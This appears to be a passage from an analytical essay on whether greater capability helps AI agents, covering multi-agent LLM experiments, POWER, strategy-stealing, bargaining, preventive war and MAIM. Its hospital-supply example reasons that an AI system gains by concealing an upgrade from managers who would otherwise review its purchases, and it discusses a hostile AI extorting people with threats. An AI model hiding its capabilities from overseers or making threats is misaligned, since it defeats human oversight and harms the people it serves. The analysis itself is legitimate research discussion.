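More recent models can also crowd a resource when they all receive the same correct information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a final chance to submit it to one of two servers. Server A had just recovered from a failure and could complete six jobs, while server B could complete two. The agents saw a correct record showing that A was working again, but couldn't see each other's choices.

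The group could complete eight jobs by sending at least six to A and at least two to B. Four of the five models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, sent all or nearly all their jobs to A and completed about six. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and completed 4.88 on average. If each agent had independently picked A with 74% probability, the group would have completed 7.40.

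These agents were not in equilibrium, unlike the drivers on the narrow roads. If the other eight choose A, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of succeeding there but is certain to succeed at B. An agent that anticipated this and chose B would improve its own chances and raise the group's total from six jobs to seven.

The record sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 6.00 jobs with it and 2.12 without it. But in a variant where A could complete only three jobs, giving every member this better information reduced the number of jobs the GPT-6 Luna group completed from 4.71 to 3.75.

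The crowding was often easy to reduce. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, without saying how to use it, GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25, and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.12, because whole groups responded to it in the same way. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A in every case. Ezaki and colleagues also report that in their earlier road experiment, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning about other drivers made the agents' route choices more alike and kept the congestion going.

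A new option can also increase what a group produces while hurting one member. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe three agents that queue for a processor with 20 cheap hours. Each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. If they take turns, all three finish the first stage, but none can afford the second at the later, higher price. Huang and colleagues let an agent that has just finished a stage move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent promoted the third, and the third often promoted the first in return. When promotions were free, these two tended to use all 20 cheap hours and finish both stages, so the second agent never got a turn and finished neither.

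### Reasoning and the public good

The agents sharing servers benefited from avoiding each other. In a *public goods game*, all the players gain if everyone contributes, but each does better by leaving it to the rest. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players start with 100 points each and either contribute them all or keep them. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the four. Contributors get back only 50 of their own 100 points, so a player ends up with 50 more by keeping them, whatever the others do. But each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so each player ends up with 200 if all four contribute and 100 if nobody does.

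Li and Shirado compared models from four companies with their *reasoning* versions, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played a one-round game 100 times.

| Model | Contributed | Reasoning version | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% |

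Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in 15 steps, and its contributions fell from 96% to 33%. This test isolates the effect of reasoning better than a comparison of two models from the same company, which may differ in other ways. Reasoning can therefore reduce cooperation on its own, although the Claude results show that it doesn't always do so by much.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 models earned 740. These figures appear to be a group's total gain compared with keeping every point, which can't exceed 4,000. Groups earned less the more o1 models they contained. Within mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions while making fewer of its own.

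A player's security level in each round is 100, because it can always keep its points. The GPT-4o groups earned nearly twice that because their members did not choose best responses. A group whose agents are better at finding best responses will lose that extra income unless something else makes contributing worthwhile.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested punishments and rewards in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using groups of seven agents over 15 rounds. All the agents in a group used the same model. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. It also chose between two communities, one of which let members spend extra tokens to reward or punish each other. Each agent could earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully, and would earn 40 if nobody did.

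| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning* | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.88 | 41.40 |
| *With reasoning* | | |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.71 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 36.95 |

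Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model, but the two groups' payoffs overlap, since GPT-4o mini earned less than o3-mini at low effort. As o3-mini's reasoning effort increased, its contributions rose and its payoffs fell, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that reasoning makes models selfish. Punishment is a likely reason for the falling payoffs. It takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, and o3-mini used more of it relative to rewards when it reasoned for longer. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort are especially uncertain because each comes from a single run.

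### Newer results on capability and cooperation

More recent research doesn't support a general rule that capable models cooperate less. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69.0% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

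More capable models sometimes cooperate better. GovSim, a 2024 simulation, gives groups of language models a shared resource such as a fishery, which runs out if they take too much. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger commercial models more often kept the resource from running out. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures in GovSim to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, and cites other work in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved a resource better.

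The difference between these games may explain much of the disagreement. An agent that overfishes will have fewer fish later, so even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back if it plans ahead, whereas planning ahead gives it no reason to contribute in a single round of the public goods game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) offers preliminary support for this explanation from a *harmony game*, in which cooperating is best for each player as well as for the group. Reasoning models cooperated in that game almost every time, which earlier models had not reliably done.

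Better reasoning doesn't always lead agents to coordinate, even when their interests coincide. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate although they had nothing to lose by doing so.

Longer memory also has mixed effects. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always contributed in a public goods game when it saw no past rounds, but only about 70% of the time when it saw 80. Llama 3.3 70B contributed almost every time, however much history it saw. Both models answered without explicit reasoning.

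### One agent improving alone

Most of these experiments change every member of a group at once, so they can show only that the group loses. This is true of Johnson's five levels, the comparison between larger and smaller commercial models, and the groups with rewards and punishments. In the server experiment, the one calculation for a single agent suggests that it would benefit from being more capable, because an agent that anticipated the crowd would be sure to finish its job.

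Li and Shirado's mixed groups come closest to testing the single-agent claim. The test is to compare the payoff of one o1 among three GPT-4o models with that of a GPT-4o among three other GPT-4o models. The o1's advantage over the rest of its own group doesn't show how these two payoffs compare. Li and Shirado conclude that the decline in cooperation eventually lowers individual earnings too, but their evidence comes from groups with different numbers of reasoning models, so it partly reflects the effect of changing several members.

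A lone reasoner that always keeps its points gets 100 plus 50 for each of the other three agents that contributes. If all three do, it gets 250 instead of the 200 it would get by contributing too. But if they respond by contributing less than two thirds of the time, it averages less than the 200 it would have earned had all four kept contributing. If they contribute half the time, for example, it averages 175 and they average 125. GPT-4o did contribute less over time when it played with o1, so a lone reasoner could be worse off for its ability while still earning more than anyone else in its group.

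## What can be inferred about more capable AI systems

Writers on AI often infer what a more capable system will do, or how well it will fare, from what it could do. Several common inferences like this are sound for a system acting alone. When other agents are present, the inferences depend on assumptions about how those agents will respond, which writers often leave unstated.

### Accepting every upgrade

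According to a familiar argument, an AI system with almost any goal will seek to become more capable, because capability would help it achieve that goal. This is an instance of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals can give an agent reasons to seek the same means.

Suppose an AI system orders supplies for a group of hospitals, and its only goal is to fill as many requests as possible. Its managers can follow its reasoning, so they let it buy without asking, and it fills 90 requests a day. An upgrade would allow it to fill 100. But the managers couldn't follow the upgraded system's reasoning. If they knew about the upgrade, they would review every purchase before it was made, and the system would fill only 70.

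If the managers can see whether the system has upgraded, it does better to refuse, because it fills 90 requests instead of 70. If it could upgrade without being discovered, it would fill 100. If the managers discover a secret upgrade with probability *d*, the system fills 100 − 30*d* requests on average, which is more than 90 when *d* is below one third. If the managers can't tell whether it has upgraded and assume the worst, they will check every purchase either way, so refusing gains it nothing. The same goal can therefore lead a system to accept, refuse or hide an upgrade, depending on what other people can observe.

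If a system could prove that it would keep to policies its managers understood, it could accept the upgrade openly and still fill at least 90 requests. To refuse the upgrade, a system would also have to foresee the managers' reaction and have a say in the decision, which developers usually make themselves. When a developer updates thousands of copies at once, each copy might be right to accept even if all of them end up worse off, like the drivers who took the new road.

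*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) describes a system that turns down something similar to an upgrade. Two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy, are about to bargain, and a fight would hurt both. Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage. If they can't agree, each makes a series of offers, every one worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, until the two series meet. The result is wasteful but better than a fight.

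Clippy might still refuse to take part in the procedure. If it is confident that Friendly would otherwise give in, it may fear that Friendly will demand more once a fight is no longer possible. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident. Friendly could also promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure, which is harder than verifying what Friendly actually does.

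A capable system will probably want any upgrade that it can keep secret or that won't change how others treat it, but it may not accept every upgrade.

### More options and more power

Alex Turner and others have made the link between options and power precise with a measure called POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. It measures an agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In a simplified form, for an agent with a set of actions and a range of possible goals,

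POWER = average over goals *R* of (max over actions *a* of *R*(*a*)).

Suppose an agent can enter one of several rooms, and the reward in each room is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. With one room, the agent's POWER is 1/2. With two rooms it is 2/3, because the agent can pick the better one, and with three it is 3/4. An extra room never lowers the highest available reward for any goal, so it can't lower the average.

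Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extends the measure to several players. One first fixes a policy for every player. A player's POWER is then the best reward it could expect by changing its own action while the others kept to their policies, averaged over its possible goals. Matching pennies, where each player has only one goal, shows how this works:

| Row player's policy | Column player's policy | Row player's POWER | Column player's POWER |
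|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | 1 |
| Heads | Fair coin | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin | Fair coin | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the row player is winning and the column player could win by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 even though only one can win. If the column player improves its play by tossing a coin, its own POWER doesn't change, but the row player's falls to 0.

Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, the players' POWER adds up to at least the fixed total, and equals that total only in equilibrium. As players improve, they stop making mistakes that others could exploit, and the sum shrinks. Stavrianos suggests that this reflects a general principle of "power-scarcity", by which one agent's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's.

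POWER holds the other players' policies fixed, so it doesn't account for how they respond to a new ability. Before Rosa learned her recipe, Carl cooked and her POWER was 3. With Carl's policy unchanged, the recipe raises it to 4. But Carl responds by no longer cooking, and Rosa gets 0. Recalculating her POWER with Carl's new policy also gives 0, so the measure is correct once somebody has worked out how Carl will respond, but it can't be used to predict his response.

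A proof that a new option increases an agent's POWER while everyone else's behaviour stays the same only repeats the argument for a lone agent. It doesn't show that the agent will end up with more POWER if others change their behaviour in response. The scarcity result also doesn't carry over to games in which interests partly overlap. Rosa lost 3 and Carl gained only 1, so most of her loss was not a gain for anyone else.

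Turner, who supervised the project, wrote in the discussion of Stavrianos's post that the post also leaves out the power a player gains by committing first, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws out the steering wheel. Turner found this problem intriguing but outside the scope of the project, which was about competition over resources.

### Keeping a share by copying

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a future in which people and the AI systems that serve them compete with AI systems that have other aims. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much. If the assumption holds, people who start with 99% of the world's resources should end up with about 99% of the influence. Influence here means *flexible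 influence*, which is resources and positions that are useful for whatever people later decide they want.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins in board games such as gomoku, where players take turns placing stones and try to get five in a row. If there were such a strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy to win. The proof assumes that an extra stone never hurts. It fails in chess, because a player who must move is sometimes worse off than one who could pass.

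For resources, the argument works best when the total is fixed and equal holdings give equal opportunities. If people own 99 of 100 equal estates, an AI system owns the other, and the people all copy its strategy, then by symmetry every owner gets the same result. Together the people keep 99% of the total. The system can't gain on them by finding a better strategy, because they would copy that too.

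A group that copies others may keep its share even as that share becomes worth less. In the game of chicken, a driver who copies an opponent's decision to go straight gets the same result as the opponent, which is a crash. Some strategies succeed only because others do something different, so they fail when everyone uses them.

The assumption can fail even for shares of resources if an agent makes threats. Suppose people hold 99 units and a hostile AI system holds 1. The system demands 9 more units and threatens to destroy half of everything, including half of its own unit. If people comply, they keep 90 units. If they refuse and the system carries out its threat, they keep 49.5. People could make the same threat, but they would gain at most 1 unit if the system gave in. If they had to carry out the threat, they would lose 49.5 units and the system would lose only 0.5. The system's threat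 works because people have more to lose, so they can't get the same advantage by copying it.

Third parties can also respond differently to the same strategy. In the truel, a weak shot who became as accurate as the best one would attract fire from players who had been ignoring them. Likewise, a government that announced a plan to build new weapons might alarm its neighbours, while an AI system that followed the same plan in secret would not.

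In the discussion of Christiano's post, Dai raises a different problem, that people may be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replies that people wouldn't have to devise the strategy themselves, because they could ask their own AI systems to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control of it. Dai objects that an AI system that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't, especially if hostile systems can exploit those mistakes. Christiano also worries that people might hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea.

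Christiano describes the assumption as a premise to use in arguments, such as the argument that a given way of building AI would have an acceptable outcome. Dai thinks it is better understood as a goal to work towards, which fits the examples above better. The assumption holds in symmetrical contests over a fixed total, and people would have to make the real world more like such a contest before they could rely on it.

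### Avoiding costly conflict

Fighting wastes resources, so for any fight there is some settlement that both sides would have preferred. DiGiovanni argues that this doesn't mean a sufficiently intelligent system would find the settlement, because what is best in hindsight can differ from what is best given what each side knew when it chose.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute a resource worth 10. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning it. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 1 and B's by either 1 or 4, and only B knows which. A thinks 4 is three times as likely as 1. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

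If fighting costs B 1, it expects 5 − 1 = 4 from a fight, so it will accept any demand up to 6. If fighting costs it 4, it expects only 1 and will accept any demand up to 9. A therefore has two sensible options:

- Demand 6, which B always accepts, and get 6.
- Demand 9, which B accepts three times in four. A gets 9 when B accepts and expects 4 when they fight, for an average of 7.75.

A demands 9, and they fight one time in four. When they do, each expects 4, although an even split would have given each 5. Neither has made a mistake, because A's demand was the best available given what it knew, and B's refusal was a best response.

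B can't prevent the fight by telling A that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proves a general version of this for a similar game between two states. In any equilibrium where A doesn't randomise its demand, B's announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. Fearon's example is Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Japan's leaders understood the two armies better than the Russians did. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have reduced its chance of winning.

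Greater capability might help. If A could find out B's true cost, it would always make a demand that B accepted. But a more capable B might also be better at bluffing, so it matters whether A's ability to find out the cost improves faster than B's ability to bluff.

DiGiovanni also distinguishes two problems that are often grouped together as failures to cooperate. In a *collective action problem*, everyone wants to move to the same outcome but can't get there by acting separately. Capable systems may be good at solving these, for example by reading each other's programs and cooperating only if the other will too. In a *bargaining problem*, the players want different outcomes, and each may hold out for its own. Greater capability isn't guaranteed to remove bargaining problems, because they come from other agents and not from nature.

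DiGiovanni points out that the best way to bargain depends on whom one expects to meet. Highly capable systems that have dealt with different opponents, or that start with different beliefs about them, may therefore settle on different ways of bargaining, even though they would all arrive at the same arithmetic. The commitment races described earlier also give them a reason to settle on one early.

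Even so, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He objects to how confidently people usually argue this. The harm from fighting is a real reason to expect peace, but in the example above a fight still happened one time in four.

### Strength that invites attack

Fearon's account of *preventive war*, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger, gives a reason to doubt that more capable states or AI systems are safer.

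In his model, two states, A and B, divide a stream of benefits every year. Suppose the stream is worth 1 a year and each state values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so the whole endless stream is worth 10 today. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. If there is a war, the winner takes all the benefits from then on, and each side loses 1 by fighting.

Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.5. B then expects to get 4 from a war (half of 10, minus 1). A can therefore demand 0.6 every year, worth 6 in total, and leave B 0.4 every year, worth the same 4 that B expects from a war.

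Now suppose B learns that A's chance will rise to 0.8 next year. After that, a war would be worth only 2 − 1 = 1 to B, so A will demand 0.9 every year. Even if A gives B everything in the first year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to B. An immediate war is still worth 4, so B attacks.

| A's chance of winning | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Will rise to 0.8, and B knows | 4 | 4 |
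| Rises to 0.8, and B finds out only afterwards | 8.7 | 1.3 |

In general, if δ is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and *c* is B's cost of war, B attacks when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

as long as A's later demand would still leave B something. In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01.

A would like to promise that it will never demand more than 0.6, and B would accept that promise if it could rely on it. But once A is stronger, it will gain by breaking the promise. As Fearon stresses, neither side has misjudged the other, and B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack.

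A smaller rise would not help A either. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.56, A could prevent a war by conceding 94% of the first year's benefits. It would get more in later years, but its total would still be 6. In this model, A gains from growing stronger only if B learns of it too late.

Fearon notes that a rising state may therefore have reason to limit its new strength or give some of it away. In the traditional European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

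### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja's summary in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) is that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, covertly at first, and with open cyberattacks or military strikes if necessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states could turn this into a stable form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think states should deter, among other things, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

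Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI research becomes automated gradually, so rivals would struggle to tell when a project had crossed the threshold for sabotage. Sabotage might also only delay a project. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. It suggests that states should set the threshold earlier, at things easier to monitor, such as advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that states may be unable to tell who attacked them.

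Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a state has little reason to stop its project, because it would lose about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a side that could reach superintelligence before being attacked could also prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence. A rival that can't see how far a project has progressed is dangerous whether or not anyone has adopted MAIM. They also argue that vague threats can deter. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

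The answer to these objections is convincing on the narrower question of whether a more capable AI system makes its owner safer. The objections weaken the claim that MAIM would make the situation stable, but they don't show that the leading project is safe. If MAIM fails to deter a rival, the rival may attack instead of threatening to.

Better protection can increase the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A data centre's owner might therefore be safer with security that a rival can get past.

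There are also reasons to think that preventive war over AI is unlikely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. The model supports the second reason, because B attacks in the example above only if war costs it less than 4, and a nuclear war would surely cost more. Disbelief protects a rising state as secrecy does, but only until its rivals change their minds. A RAND analysis quoted in the newsletter Import AI finds that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive military advantage.

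A rising state could also try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could commit not to use a decisive advantage against its adversaries. This would be hard if the adversaries were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it. If they were uncertain, more modest reassurances might be enough to keep them from attacking.

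### When one system is far ahead

All of these objections assume that other agents' responses affect the system's payoff. If one system is so far ahead that its payoff depends only on its own policy, the argument for a lone agent applies again, and the system can accept any upgrade openly.

Fearon's model shows how a lead can reach that point. Suppose A is certain to win any war from next year on and will then take everything. The most B can get from peace is all of the first year's benefits, worth 1. If A's chance of winning today is 0.5, B expects 4 from an immediate war and attacks. B expects less than 1 and gives in if A's chance today is above 0.8. A rising power is therefore in most danger when others can see its lead coming and can still act against it.

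People disagree about whether any AI system will get past this stage. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one, and that rivals who didn't notice until afterward would have no chance to respond.

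However, a large lead in general ability isn't always enough. Bobble, the investment bot, could be far more intelligent than Alice and still get nothing from her, because it needs her to sign up. The argument for a lone agent applies only if the system can get what it wants without anyone's consent, or can take by force or deceit what others won't give.

### A system's loss and people's gain

Greater capability can hurt the AI system that has it, but that doesn't necessarily make people safer. Outside zero-sum games, one player's loss need not be anyone else's gain. When Bobble gained a memory, it lost everything, and Alice lost almost everything too. In the preventive war, A lost 2 and B gained nothing. A fight between two AI systems could also harm people who had no part in it.

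The way people respond to known upgrades also affects whether they hear about the next one. The hospitals' managers sensibly check every purchase an upgraded system makes, but the system then fills 70 requests a day if it reports its upgrade and 100 if it conceals it. The managers could reduce the incentive to conceal an upgrade by getting better at detecting secret ones, or by restoring some of the system's freedom after testing it. If testing let them trust the upgraded system completely, it would fill 100 requests openly, and neither it nor the hospitals would lose anything.
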